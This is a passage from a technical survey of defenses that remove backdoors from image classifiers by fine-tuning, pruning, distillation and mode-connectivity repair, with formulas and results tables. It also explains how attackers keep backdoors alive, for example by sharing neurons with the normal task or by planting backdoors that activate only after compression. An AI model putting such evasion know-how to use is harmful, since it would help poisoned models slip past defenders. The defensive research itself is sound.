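where L is the loss on the clean set, ε is a temporary change to the weights, T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute size of each weight and ρ limits the size of the change. Each training step has two parts. The first finds the nearby weights at which the loss is worst, using the approximation

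ε = ρ T²∇L / ‖T∇L‖.

The second step computes the gradient at the temporarily changed weights, where the loss is higher and the gradient therefore larger, and applies it to the original weights. The factor T² concentrates the temporary change on large weights. If two weights have the same gradient but one is three times as large, its temporary change is nine times as large.

FT-SAM can't directly perturb the weights of a neuron that is completely inactive on the clean set, because a gradient of zero also makes ε zero. But perturbing earlier layers may activate the neuron. In the networks that Mingli Zhu and colleagues measured, gradients were much larger under FT-SAM than in ordinary fine-tuning, and largest in the neurons most involved in the backdoor.

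With 5% of the training data as a clean set and 10% poisoning, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 2.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%. The difference was greatest for attacks such as Blended (4.9% with FT-SAM against 82.2% with ordinary fine-tuning) and SSBA (2.8% against 90.0%). Both methods worked well against BadNets and WaNet. With only 1% of the data (500 images), FT-SAM still cut the ASR of the Blended backdoor to 3.0%, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 90.8%.

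A simplified version of FT-SAM was less effective at lower poisoning rates. Min and colleagues wrote it because the original code was not yet public. Against BadNets, it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.0% at 5% poisoning, 23.7% at 1% and 43.0% at 0.5%. Against the label-consistent attack, the ASR was still 84.4% at the lowest poisoning rate. The full method might have done better, but larger weight changes evidently don't always separate tangled features.

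### Changing only the last layer

In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) also looked at the shape of the loss. They found that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than clean ones, meaning that the loss on clean images rises more steeply as the weights move away. They suggest this is because the network had to fit clean and poisoned data at once. They argue that moving the network to a flatter minimum removes the backdoor, and that changing the last layer, which has only 5,120 weights on CIFAR-10, is enough.

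Ordinary gradient steps on the last layer did not work. With a learning rate of 0.01, BadNets still had an ASR of 98.3% after 100 epochs. The researchers therefore used natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F:

θ ← θ − αF⁻¹∇L.

F measures how much the network's predictions change when its weights change. In a direction where a step hardly affects the predictions, F is small and its inverse is large, so the method takes a much bigger step there. The loss also has a penalty,

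L = cross-entropy + (η/2) Σ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²,

where θ̄ holds the original weights and the Fᵢᵢ come from the original network and the clean set. The penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean images.

Natural-gradient fine-tuning (NGF) on 500 clean images reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 100% to 1.9% and that of Blended to 0.4%. Over 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell by 95.0 points and accuracy by 3.3. A run took 38 seconds, about half as long as fine-tuning the whole network. NGF was least effective against an attack whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features, and that attack's ASR was still 24.6% after fine-tuning.

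Min and colleagues' linear probing also trains only the last layer with ordinary gradient steps, but it removed BadNets at the same 10% poisoning rate. They used learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, at least 30 times higher than Karim and colleagues' rate. Much of NGF's success may therefore come from the size of its steps. The case for flatness is also incomplete, because networks repaired with NGF reached flatter minima than networks that never had a backdoor.

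NGF leaves the features alone, so it should work poorly when they are tangled, and it did in tests by Min and colleagues. At low poisoning rates, it left an average ASR of 15.0% on CIFAR-10, 21.5% on GTSRB and 45.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In 2024, Karim and colleagues published a successor, FIP, which *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists alongside FT-SAM and FST among the current fine-tuning defenses.

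The NGF experiments also show how much "ordinary fine-tuning" can vary between papers. Two groups fine-tuned every layer of the same type of network, with the same attack, poisoning rate, learning rate and number of epochs:

| Study | Clean set | ASR of Blended afterwards | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingli Zhu and colleagues | 1% | 88.0% | 93.4% → 92.1% |
| Karim and colleagues | 1% | 4.8% | 94.1% → 87.6% |

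In the second study, fine-tuning removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. This drop suggests that those networks moved much further from their starting weights, perhaps because of settings such as momentum or batch size. It is therefore hard to judge fine-tuning by its ASR without also knowing the accuracy.

### Forgetting first, then relearning

Selective Amnesia (SEAM) addresses the small loss by making it large. Rui Zhu, Di Tang and colleagues, who later wrote *Gradient Shaping*, first train the network on a few clean images with randomly chosen wrong labels until it can no longer do its task. They then retrain it on a separate set with correct labels. Both stages use only the ordinary classification loss.

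The theory behind it treats the network as approximately linear around its current weights. Training on new data then changes the weights by

Δw = φᵀ(φφᵀ + cI)⁻¹(y − f),

where φ describes how the network's outputs on the new images depend on its weights, c is a small constant, y contains the labels and f the network's current answers. When the answers already match the labels, y − f is close to zero and so is Δw. Random wrong labels make the difference as large as possible for a given set of images. For the network that was 99% sure of its stop sign, a wrong label increases the push on the stop sign score from 0.01 to 0.99.

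Rui Zhu and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%. They trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean images, 100 of which had wrong labels, then repeated the test with 200 wrong labels, and so on up to all 1,000. Accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero as the number of wrong labels grew, and the ASR fell slightly faster.

Relearning then has to restore the normal task without the backdoor. According to the theory, training on clean images restores the network's old behavior on similar inputs, but triggered images are different enough that the backdoor does not return. That assumption is weakest for the tangled backdoors that Min and colleagues found at low poisoning rates, where the network represents triggered images almost like clean images of the target class. SEAM's main tests did not isolate this case.

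On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST, SEAM used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting (about 50 images for CIFAR-10) and 10% for relearning (about 5,000 images). Forgetting ends once accuracy falls below 20% on a ten-class task, and relearning ends once the network recovers 97% of its original accuracy. On networks from TrojAI, a US government competition for detecting backdoors, 0.1% of the training data was enough for relearning.

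The researchers report results as fidelity, which is accuracy minus ASR after the repair, divided by the original accuracy. With 0.1% of the training data, SEAM reached a fidelity of about 90% in under a minute. Fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and a distillation method took around an hour and reached between 50% and just over 70%. Fidelity combines two kinds of failure, lost accuracy and a surviving backdoor. For a network that started with 92% accuracy, a fidelity of 90% could mean 83% accuracy and an ASR of zero, or its original accuracy and an ASR of 9%.

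### Larger images and other tasks

Most of these results come from CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defenses of various kinds in more than 3,000 experiments, on datasets ranging from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They found that the defenses' performance on easy datasets did not carry over to hard ones.

Fine-tuning methods show some of the same weakness, mostly as lost accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR to 1.2%, but accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%. FST reduced the ASR to 0.2% with a larger pretrained network, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%. (A never-poisoned network can also lose accuracy under the same treatment, so not all of this is the price of removing a backdoor.)

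*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports a worse case from retesting FT-SAM on ImageNet200, a 200-class dataset. BackdoorBench's default settings reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%, so the researchers shortened training to 25 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the method had usually settled within 20 epochs anyway.

Backdoors are even harder to remove from object detectors, which locate things in a scene as well as name them. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) developed a version of fine-tuning for these models and tested it on traffic signs and on VOC, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects. With a clean set of 5% of the training data, the median ASR was 3.7% for the traffic signs and 16.3% for VOC. With a quarter as much clean data, it rose to 10.8% and 26.9%. With the full 5%, the best existing defense in the comparison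 left ASRs of 65.3% and 94.5%.

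## When does pruning remove a backdoor?

Pruning assumes that a small set of neurons carries the backdoor and that the network can do its normal work without them. If so, a defender can delete those neurons and leave every other weight unchanged. In image classifiers, defenders usually delete filters, which papers on pruning also call neurons. A filter is a group of weights that scans the image for one pattern, and deleting it means setting those weights to zero.

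Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, pruned a small backdoored network that reads handwritten digits. Deleting two neurons in the second layer cut the attack success rate to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. When they deleted 150 neurons in a later layer, the attack success rate was still 4.42% and accuracy fell to 92.48%. Whether pruning can remove a backdoor without much loss of accuracy can therefore depend on which layer is pruned.

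### Trigger-activated change

Someone who knows the trigger can find the backdoor's neurons by showing the network each picture twice, with and without it. Zheng and colleagues introduced a measure of the difference in 2022, trigger-activated change, or TAC. For neuron i it is

TACᵢ = average over x of [ hᵢ(T(x)) − hᵢ(x) ],

where hᵢ is the neuron's activation, x is a clean picture and T adds the trigger. If a neuron in the road-sign classifier averages 0.1 on bare stop signs and 3.1 on stickered ones, its TAC is 3.0. The average is informative because the same trigger tends to excite the same neurons in different pictures.

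A defender can't compute TAC because they don't have the trigger. Experimenters who planted the backdoor themselves do have it, so they can use TAC to test criteria that need only clean images. They rank neurons by one of these criteria, then count how many of the top neurons also have a high TAC. The test is imperfect, since a neuron can respond to the trigger without affecting the model's output. Pruning methods differ mainly in the criterion they use in place of TAC.

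### Low activity on clean images

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored face-recognition network, they found neurons that stayed dormant on ordinary faces and became active on faces wearing the trigger, a pair of sunglasses. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activation and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images drops below a chosen limit. This requires no training, so it takes little compute.

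Pruning first removes neurons that no input activates, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the ASR falls. Next it removes neurons that the normal task depends on, and accuracy falls too. Liu and colleagues stopped once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for the sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a noise pattern in recordings of spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for a Post-it on road signs.

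ASR fell sharply only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The backdoor may have occupied less of the layer than that, because the method ranks neurons by activity and deletes unused ones before it reaches the backdoor's. The defender can't see the ASR, so they have to keep deleting until accuracy suffers.

An attacker can defeat this ranking by making the network use the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues built such an attack and responded by fine-tuning the network after pruning it, a combination they named fine-pruning. In some cases, fine-pruning reduced the ASR to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%. When Wu and Wang tried it against a Blended backdoor with 500 clean images, the ASR was still 65.4%.

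### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

A neuron can output 0 on clean images and still be close to firing. For example, a neuron that detects a sticker might output max(0, w·x + b), with b = −1.0 and w·x = 0.9 for a stop sign without a sticker. The sum is −0.1, so the output is 0. Increasing the weights by 40% and moving b 40% closer to 0 raises the sum to 1.26 − 0.60 = 0.66, so the neuron fires without a sticker.

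Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang published in 2021, looks for neurons like this one. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and searches for the values that cause the most errors on clean images. With these changes, two backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one. In most of their errors, they predicted the target label, although no image contained the trigger.

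To decide what to delete, ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and solves

min over m [ αL(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ],

where L is the loss on the clean set and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by its own factor. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second pushes down the masks of neurons that a small disturbance could turn against the normal task. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, and deleted every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2. ANP leaves the remaining weights as they were. It also has much less to learn than fine-tuning does, because ResNet-18, the network they used on CIFAR-10, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons.

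With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) reduced the average attack success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning at a fairly high learning rate reduced the average attack success rate to 3.0% but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. ANP took about four minutes and fine-tuning about a minute and a half.

The result depends on how strongly the search disturbs the network. Against a Blended backdoor with ε = 0.1, a one-step search left an ASR of 65.2% and a ten-step search left 0.9%, but with ε = 0.4, one step left 0.5% and ten steps left 31.3%. A weak disturbance misses some of the backdoor's neurons, and a very strong one makes so many normal neurons look suspicious that the ranking no longer identifies the backdoor's. Wu and Wang suggest that a defender choose settings on a known attack, such as BadNets, and reuse them on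 the suspicious network. This works if the unknown backdoor is similar enough to the known one.

### Response to unlearning

Several later methods make the network unlearn its normal task and observe which neurons respond. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) trained backdoored networks to maximize their error on the clean set until their accuracy fell to chance. The backdoor largely survives this training, so the network tends to give every image the target label, and the defender can then identify that label.

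Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) then freezes the damaged weights, gives each filter a mask that starts at 1, and trains only the masks to restore accuracy on the same images. No mask can rise above 1, so training can only weaken filters. Finally, RNP returns to the original, undamaged network and deletes the filters whose masks fell the most. If the second stage could adjust every weight separately, it would undo the damage without showing which filters to delete. A version that worked this way hardly affected the backdoor in tests.

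On CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average ASR of 12 attacks from 96.3% to 5.0%, compared with 14.3% for ANP and 56.5% for fine-pruning. RNP removed a BadNets backdoor by deleting 41 neurons, while ANP deleted 94. The gap was largest for an attack that optimizes its poisoned images to have nearly the same features as clean ones. Against this attack, ANP left an ASR of 74.8% even after deleting 199 neurons, while RNP left 1.8%.

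More data can make RNP perform worse, which a defender might not expect. When Li and colleagues gave it 10% of the training data instead of 1%, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. They also report that RNP struggles at poisoning rates of 1% or less, where the backdoor's neurons are harder to tell from normal ones. Fine-tuning also has trouble at low poisoning rates, probably for a related reason.

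Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, skipped the masks and measured how far each neuron's weights move during unlearning:

neuron weight change = Σ |weight after unlearning − weight before|,

summed over the neuron's incoming weights. They compared unlearning on clean images with unlearning on triggered images, which only an experimenter can do. The same neurons tended to change most in both.

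This is consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that clean unlearning mostly spares the backdoor's neurons, because a neuron can change a lot and keep its function. Lin and colleagues found that clean unlearning made neurons respond more strongly to triggered images. Strengthening the route to the target label is an easy way to make the network misclassify clean images, so these neurons change a lot while the backdoor survives.

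Ranking neurons by activity and ranking them by weight change can give different orders. The invented scores below illustrate this for five neurons in the road-sign classifier, where a defender will delete two.

| Neuron | Responds to | Activation on clean signs | Weight change | TAC (unknown to the defender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | The yellow sticker | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
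| C | A rare kind of sign | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| D | Anything yellow, including the sticker | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| E | Red octagons | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

A defender who prunes by low activity deletes A and B, while one who prunes by weight change deletes B and D. The first defender would have to delete C before reaching D, and the classifier would then stop recognizing the rare sign. But D also helps the classifier recognize yellow warning signs, so deleting it would reduce accuracy on those.

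Lin and colleagues handle neurons like D by zeroing only part of them. They select the 15% of neurons that changed most, pool their weights, and zero the 70% of those weights that changed most. Zeroing weights until the ASR of a BadNets backdoor was close to zero left accuracy at 80.9%, compared with 69.5% when they zeroed whole neurons. Fine-tuning then restored accuracy to about 91% but also brought back some of the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the ASR of Blended from 0% to 6.4% and that of SSBA to 7.6%. With a penalty on large gradients, the ASRs were 2.6% and 1.7%.

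In the test, weight change identified more of the high-TAC neurons than clean activity, ANP's masks or RNP's masks did, regardless of how many neurons were selected.

Nay Myat Min, Pham and Sun (2024) apply the same idea to the last layer alone in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*. Each neuron in that layer produces the score for one class, so deleting a neuron would delete a class. Their method, unlearning and relearning (ULRL), instead resets the weights of suspicious neurons to random values and retrains the network with a penalty that turns those weights away from their old direction.

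In a worked example of ULRL on a Blended backdoor in CIFAR-10, the neuron for the target class had a change score of 23.2 and one other neuron had 12.4, both far above the cutoff of 3.5. ULRL reset these two neurons out of ten, a total of 1,026 parameters. After eight epochs of retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.49% and accuracy was 90.4%, about three points below its starting level. Over 12 attacks with 1% of the training data, the average ASR was 1.2% with ULRL and 11.4% with feature shift tuning.

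### How much to prune

Lin and colleagues and Min and colleagues both tested three older methods on a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor. They almost certainly used the same networks, because the starting accuracy and ASR in the two papers match to the second decimal place for this attack and seven others. The network started at 93.5% clean accuracy and 99.9% ASR, and the table gives both figures after each repair.

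| Study | Clean set | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 5% | 93.2% / 99.3% | 93.0% / 84.9% | 88.8% / 79.7% |
| Nay Myat Min and colleagues | 1% | 91.7% / 10.0% | 87.0% / 5.3% | 70.4% / 0% |

The second group had a fifth as much clean data and got much lower ASRs, but it lost more accuracy with every method. The most likely explanation is that its settings removed more of the network. Someone who saw only the accuracy results would have preferred Lin and colleagues' version of ANP, which lost half a point, but that network still gave the target label to 85% of triggered images.

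Lin and colleagues' own method also did worse when other researchers tested it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues retested it for *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* and got an average ASR of 47.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.2% in the original paper. One network ended with an accuracy of 29.2% and an ASR of 91.4%. They had replaced the gradient penalty with ordinary fine-tuning because accuracy dropped sharply with the penalty, so they did not test exactly the method that Lin and colleagues proposed.

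### Estimating the trigger's effect from clean images

Iwahana and colleagues try to estimate TAC itself, but only in the latent representation, the set of numbers that enters the last layer. The trigger can change the network's answer only by changing these numbers. A defender who knew how the trigger shifts them could therefore predict the network's answers to triggered images without seeing any.

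For each class k, the method looks for the smallest single shift s that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

Here x̂ᵢ is the latent representation of image i, and w_j holds the last layer's weights for class j. With 2,500 images and ten classes, there are 22,500 conditions, but only the image that is hardest to move matters for each rival class, so nine conditions are enough. The resulting problem is convex, and standard software solves it exactly.

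With only two classes, the shortest shift has length m/‖w_k − w_j‖, where m is the amount by which the hardest stop sign falls short of "speed limit". For example, if the shortfall is 6 and the weight difference has a norm of 2, the shift has length 3. If backdoor training has moved the "speed limit" boundary closer to the stop signs, so that the shortfall is only 3, a shift of 1.5 is enough.

This gives the defender a way to find the target class. Iwahana and colleagues compute the length of the shift for every class, subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, and look for a score below a cutoff. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the target class scored −2.35 and the next lowest class −0.44. The lowest score in a clean network was −1.48, and the cutoff was −2.0. The method found the target for all six attacks on all three datasets, but the cutoff has to suit the dataset. They used −3.5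 on Tiny-ImageNet because a clean network reached −2.45. The method also assumes a single target class.

The smallest shift need not be the one that the trigger causes, because a small change in pixels can have a large effect inside a network. Iwahana and colleagues argue that triggers cause small latent changes because they are small by design, but this doesn't follow. Their measurements are more convincing, since the computed shift correlated strongly with the true TAC on CIFAR-10, and its largest entries overlapped well with the highest-TAC neurons on all three datasets.

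They then fine-tune the network so that it gives the right answer with or without the shift:

minimize the average of ℓ(f(x), y) + β ℓ(g(x̂ + s), y),

where f is the whole network, g is the last layer, y is the correct label, ℓ is the classification loss and β sets the weight of the second term. With 5% of the training data, the average ASR of six attacks fell to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on GTSRB and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points. With only 1% of the data, GTSRB accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 70.2%. FT-SAM did about as well on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 2.0%, but left 34.1% on GTSRB.

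The same shift can guide pruning, because its largest entries mark the neurons to delete. Iwahana and colleagues tried this, which comes close to testing pruning when the backdoor neurons are already known. Pruning alone left an ASR of 69.89% for Trojan, an attack whose trigger in these experiments was a small sunflower. The table compares the approaches on several networks.

| Dataset and attack | Pruning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the shift |
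|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 37.7% | 100% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 69.9% | 97.9% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 43.6% | 41.6% | 1.7% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 0.3% | 98.8% | 6.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blended | 32.6% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Fine-tuning after pruning restored both BadNets backdoors almost completely, although the clean set contained no triggered images. Pruning had appeared to work on GTSRB, where it reduced the attack success rate to 0.3%. Enough of the backdoor must have survived in the unpruned neurons for ordinary training to rebuild it, perhaps because the network also uses those neurons for the normal task.

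On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning had the opposite effect and reduced the average ASR from 16.8% to 0.2%. Pruning may be only partly responsible for this result, because in Lin and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR of four of seven attacks to below 2%, though not that of Blended.

The experiment deleted 20% of the neurons for every attack. A different share might have removed more of the backdoor, so these figures may understate what pruning can do. They still suggest that a better ranking is not enough when the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task. Deleting a shared neuron removes both functions, whereas adjusting its weights can remove the backdoor and keep the normal function.

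### Pruning with very few clean images

Pruning should have an advantage when clean images are scarce, because a few thousand masks are easier to fit than millions of weights. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with as few as two images per class, or 20 in total on CIFAR-10.

Their method learns a mask and its inverse together. The mask should leave a network that does the normal task without the backdoor, and the inverse should leave one that keeps the backdoor and fails at the normal task. Most filters serve both and have to stay in both networks. Each filter therefore has two learned numbers, a and s, and

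mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s·σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s·σ(k(a − 0.5)),

where σ is the sigmoid function and k is large enough to make it act almost like a switch. If a is close to 1, the mask is about 1 and the inverse is about s. If a is close to 0, they trade places. A filter with s = 1 stays in both networks, and a filter with s = 0 stays in only one.

Training starts by finding the filters that matter for clean images. It then searches for small changes to clean images that alter the original network's prediction and make the inverse network give the same new prediction. Because the inverse network lacks filters that the normal task needs, these changes tend to work through the backdoor and can substitute for the unknown trigger. Training then adjusts the mask so that the pruned network classifies the changed images correctly, and repeats the search and adjustment.

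The researchers ran 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. The table gives medians for the invertible masks, ANP and FT-SAM. "Recovery gap" measures how far the repaired network falls short of labelling triggered images correctly. Lower is better in every column.

| Images per class | Method | Accuracy lost | ASR | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Invertible masks | 17.3% | 5.6% | 38.9% |
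| 2 | ANP | 0% | 51.4% | 65.8% |
| 2 | FT-SAM | 19.0% | 4.6% | 55.3% |
| 10 | Invertible masks | 9.8% | 4.7% | 28.5% |
| 10 | ANP | 0% | 25.2% | 58.5% |
| 10 | FT-SAM | 3.6% | 4.8% | 33.7% |
| 100 | Invertible masks | 6.5% | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| 100 | ANP | 0% | 16.7% | 56.9% |
| 100 | FT-SAM | 0% | 3.3% | 15.5% |

With two images per class, the masks suppressed the backdoor about as well as FT-SAM did and restored many more correct labels. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better on all three measures. The case for pruning is therefore strongest when clean data is extremely scarce, but even then a median accuracy loss of 17.3% may be unacceptable. ANP kept its accuracy at every size but left far more of the backdoor in place, so fitting fewer numbers evidently does not guarantee success.

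Dunnett and colleagues also tried the masks on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no filters to delete in most layers. They pruned dimensions of the internal representation instead. The ASR of BadNets fell below 7%, but an attack that varies its trigger from image to image kept an ASR of at least 67%, even with 100 clean images per class.

### Backdoors that compression activates

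Compression shifts every class score slightly, which is why a backdoor can stay dormant until someone compresses the network. Suppose the original classifier gives a stop sign with the trigger sticker a score of 5.0 for "stop sign" and 4.8 for "speed limit", so it classifies the sign correctly. If rounding the weights moves these scores to 4.9 and 5.1, the compressed classifier labels the same sign "speed limit". An attacker can make the margin this narrow for images with the trigger while keeping it wide for clean images.

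Measuring the ASR before compression will miss a backdoor that activates only afterward, so the test has to use the network in the form that will run on the device. Such backdoors also make pruning riskier as a defense, because pruning is itself a form of compression. A defender who deletes neurons to remove one backdoor could activate another, and measuring clean accuracy would not reveal it.

*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, presents a defense against such backdoors. As the title suggests, the defense concerns the margins between logits, which are the class scores. In the example, "stop sign" led by only 0.2, and rounding shifted that margin by 0.4. If it had led by 2.0, the same rounding would not have changed the answer.

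## Can a clean model be rebuilt from a backdoored one?

Fine-tuning and pruning repair the existing network, whereas model rebuilding replaces it. Rebuilding methods differ in how much of the old network they keep. Retraining keeps none of it, while subtraction tries to remove only the backdoor.

### Retraining from scratch

A defender who trains a new network from random weights doesn't need to know about the trigger, because nothing from the old network remains. But they need enough clean data to teach the whole task, and defenders rarely have that much. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, trained new CIFAR-10 networks on small clean sets. Accuracy was 50% with 2,500 images and 20% with 50 images, compared with 88% for a network trained on the full clean dataset.

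These networks were never trained on the trigger, but their ASRs were between 0.3% and 3.2% because a weak classifier sometimes misclassifies inputs as the target label. An ASR of 2% or 3% after a repair is therefore no evidence that any of the backdoor is left.

For large models, the cost of training is an obstacle too. OpenAI trained CLIP, which matches images with text, on 400 million images it has not released. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) call full retraining prohibitively expensive at that scale.

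### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). A defender would like a clean teacher but doesn't have one.

One method, BCU, uses the backdoored network as the teacher. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the defender copies the network, replaces some of the copy's weights with random values (more of them in deeper layers) and trains the copy to match the original's class probabilities on clean images. The random values damage both the copy's performance on the normal task and the backdoor, and training on clean images should restore only the former. Because the teacher's outputs are the training targets, the images don't need labels and can even come from a different dataset, so BCU has looser requirements for its clean data than fine-tuning does.

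Neural Attention Distillation (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) keeps all the backdoored network's weights as a starting point. It first fine-tunes a copy of the network on the clean set to act as a teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same images, with a penalty if its activity is concentrated in different parts of the picture from the teacher's.

To measure this, they add up the squared activations of all the filters in a layer at each position, which gives an attention map A = Σ Fᵢ². The penalty for that layer is

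‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖,

where T stands for the teacher and S for the student. The full loss is the ordinary classification loss plus β times the sum of these penalties. Suppose a picture has three regions and the teacher's map is (3, 4, 0). A student with the map (6, 8, 0) pays no penalty, because both maps become (0.6, 0.8, 0) after division by their lengths. A student with the map (0, 4, 3) pays 0.85.

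Li and colleagues argue that this penalty affects the backdoor's neurons even when clean images don't activate them. But when a neuron's activation h is zero, the derivative of h² is also zero, so the penalty gives the neuron no gradient, just as in ordinary fine-tuning.

They tested neural attention distillation (NAD) on six kinds of trigger, using 5% of the training data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each repair. The "Sinusoidal" trigger is a faint striped pattern, and the "Reflection" trigger imitates a reflection in glass.

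| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Trojan | 71.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Blended | 36.6% | 93.6% | 64.3% | 4.0% |
| Label-consistent | 75.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| Sinusoidal | 9.2% | 74.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Reflection | 14.4% | 63.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |

NAD reduced average accuracy by 2.7 points, slightly less than the other methods did. With 1% of the data, NAD left an average ASR of 35.9%. The researchers used a different β for each attack. They suggest that a defender increase β until accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level.

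NAD needs a second network and a second round of training, which ordinary fine-tuning does not. It also depends on the first round having worked. When Li and colleagues used the untreated backdoored network as the teacher, the ASR fell only slightly. They recommend stopping the student's training after about five epochs, because longer imitation can pass on what remains of a fine-tuned teacher's backdoor. A teacher trained from scratch has no backdoor to pass on, but it produces a less accurate student. In a test on BadNets, such a teacher, with 61.2% accuracy, produced a student with 74.5%, compared with 81.2% under the standard method.

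Later tests fit this explanation. In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), NAD reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 2.1%, but left it at 97.7% for Blended and 77.4% for SSBA. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same share of clean data had also failed on Blended and SSBA in Mingli Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so the teachers in the later tests probably still had most of their backdoors.

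A follow-up, *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022), also matches the relationships among a network's attention maps. In its best result across six attacks, it reduced the ASR by 94.85% more than NAD did.

### Following a curve between two networks

Mode connectivity repair starts with two backdoored networks. Zhao and colleagues trained both on the same poisoned data and joined them with a curve,

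φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the two networks' weights and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. At t = 0 the formula gives the first network, and at t = 1 the second. The defender trains only θ. Each step picks a random t, runs clean images through the network at that point and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. The defender then picks a point on the curve and keeps the network there.

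Accuracy tends to be lowest at the exact middle of the path, so the best point is usually elsewhere. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the ASR fell from nearly 100% at the ends to nearly zero by t = 0.1 and t = 0.9. At t = 0.1 the weights are 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂, so a fairly small share of θ was enough.

The table shows clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 for VGG, an older type of image classifier, for each number of clean images used. The two original networks were 85% and 87% accurate. The noise baseline randomly changes the first network's weights and uses no images.

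| Method | 2,500 images | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, t = 0.1 | 88% / 1.1% | 83% / 0.8% | 80% / 1.5% | 77% / 3.3% | 63% / 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% / 1.5% | 82% / 0.9% | 78% / 0.5% | 74% / 1.9% | 46% / 2.8% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88% / 43% | 85% / 49% | 83% / 81% | 82% / 79% | 81% / 82% |
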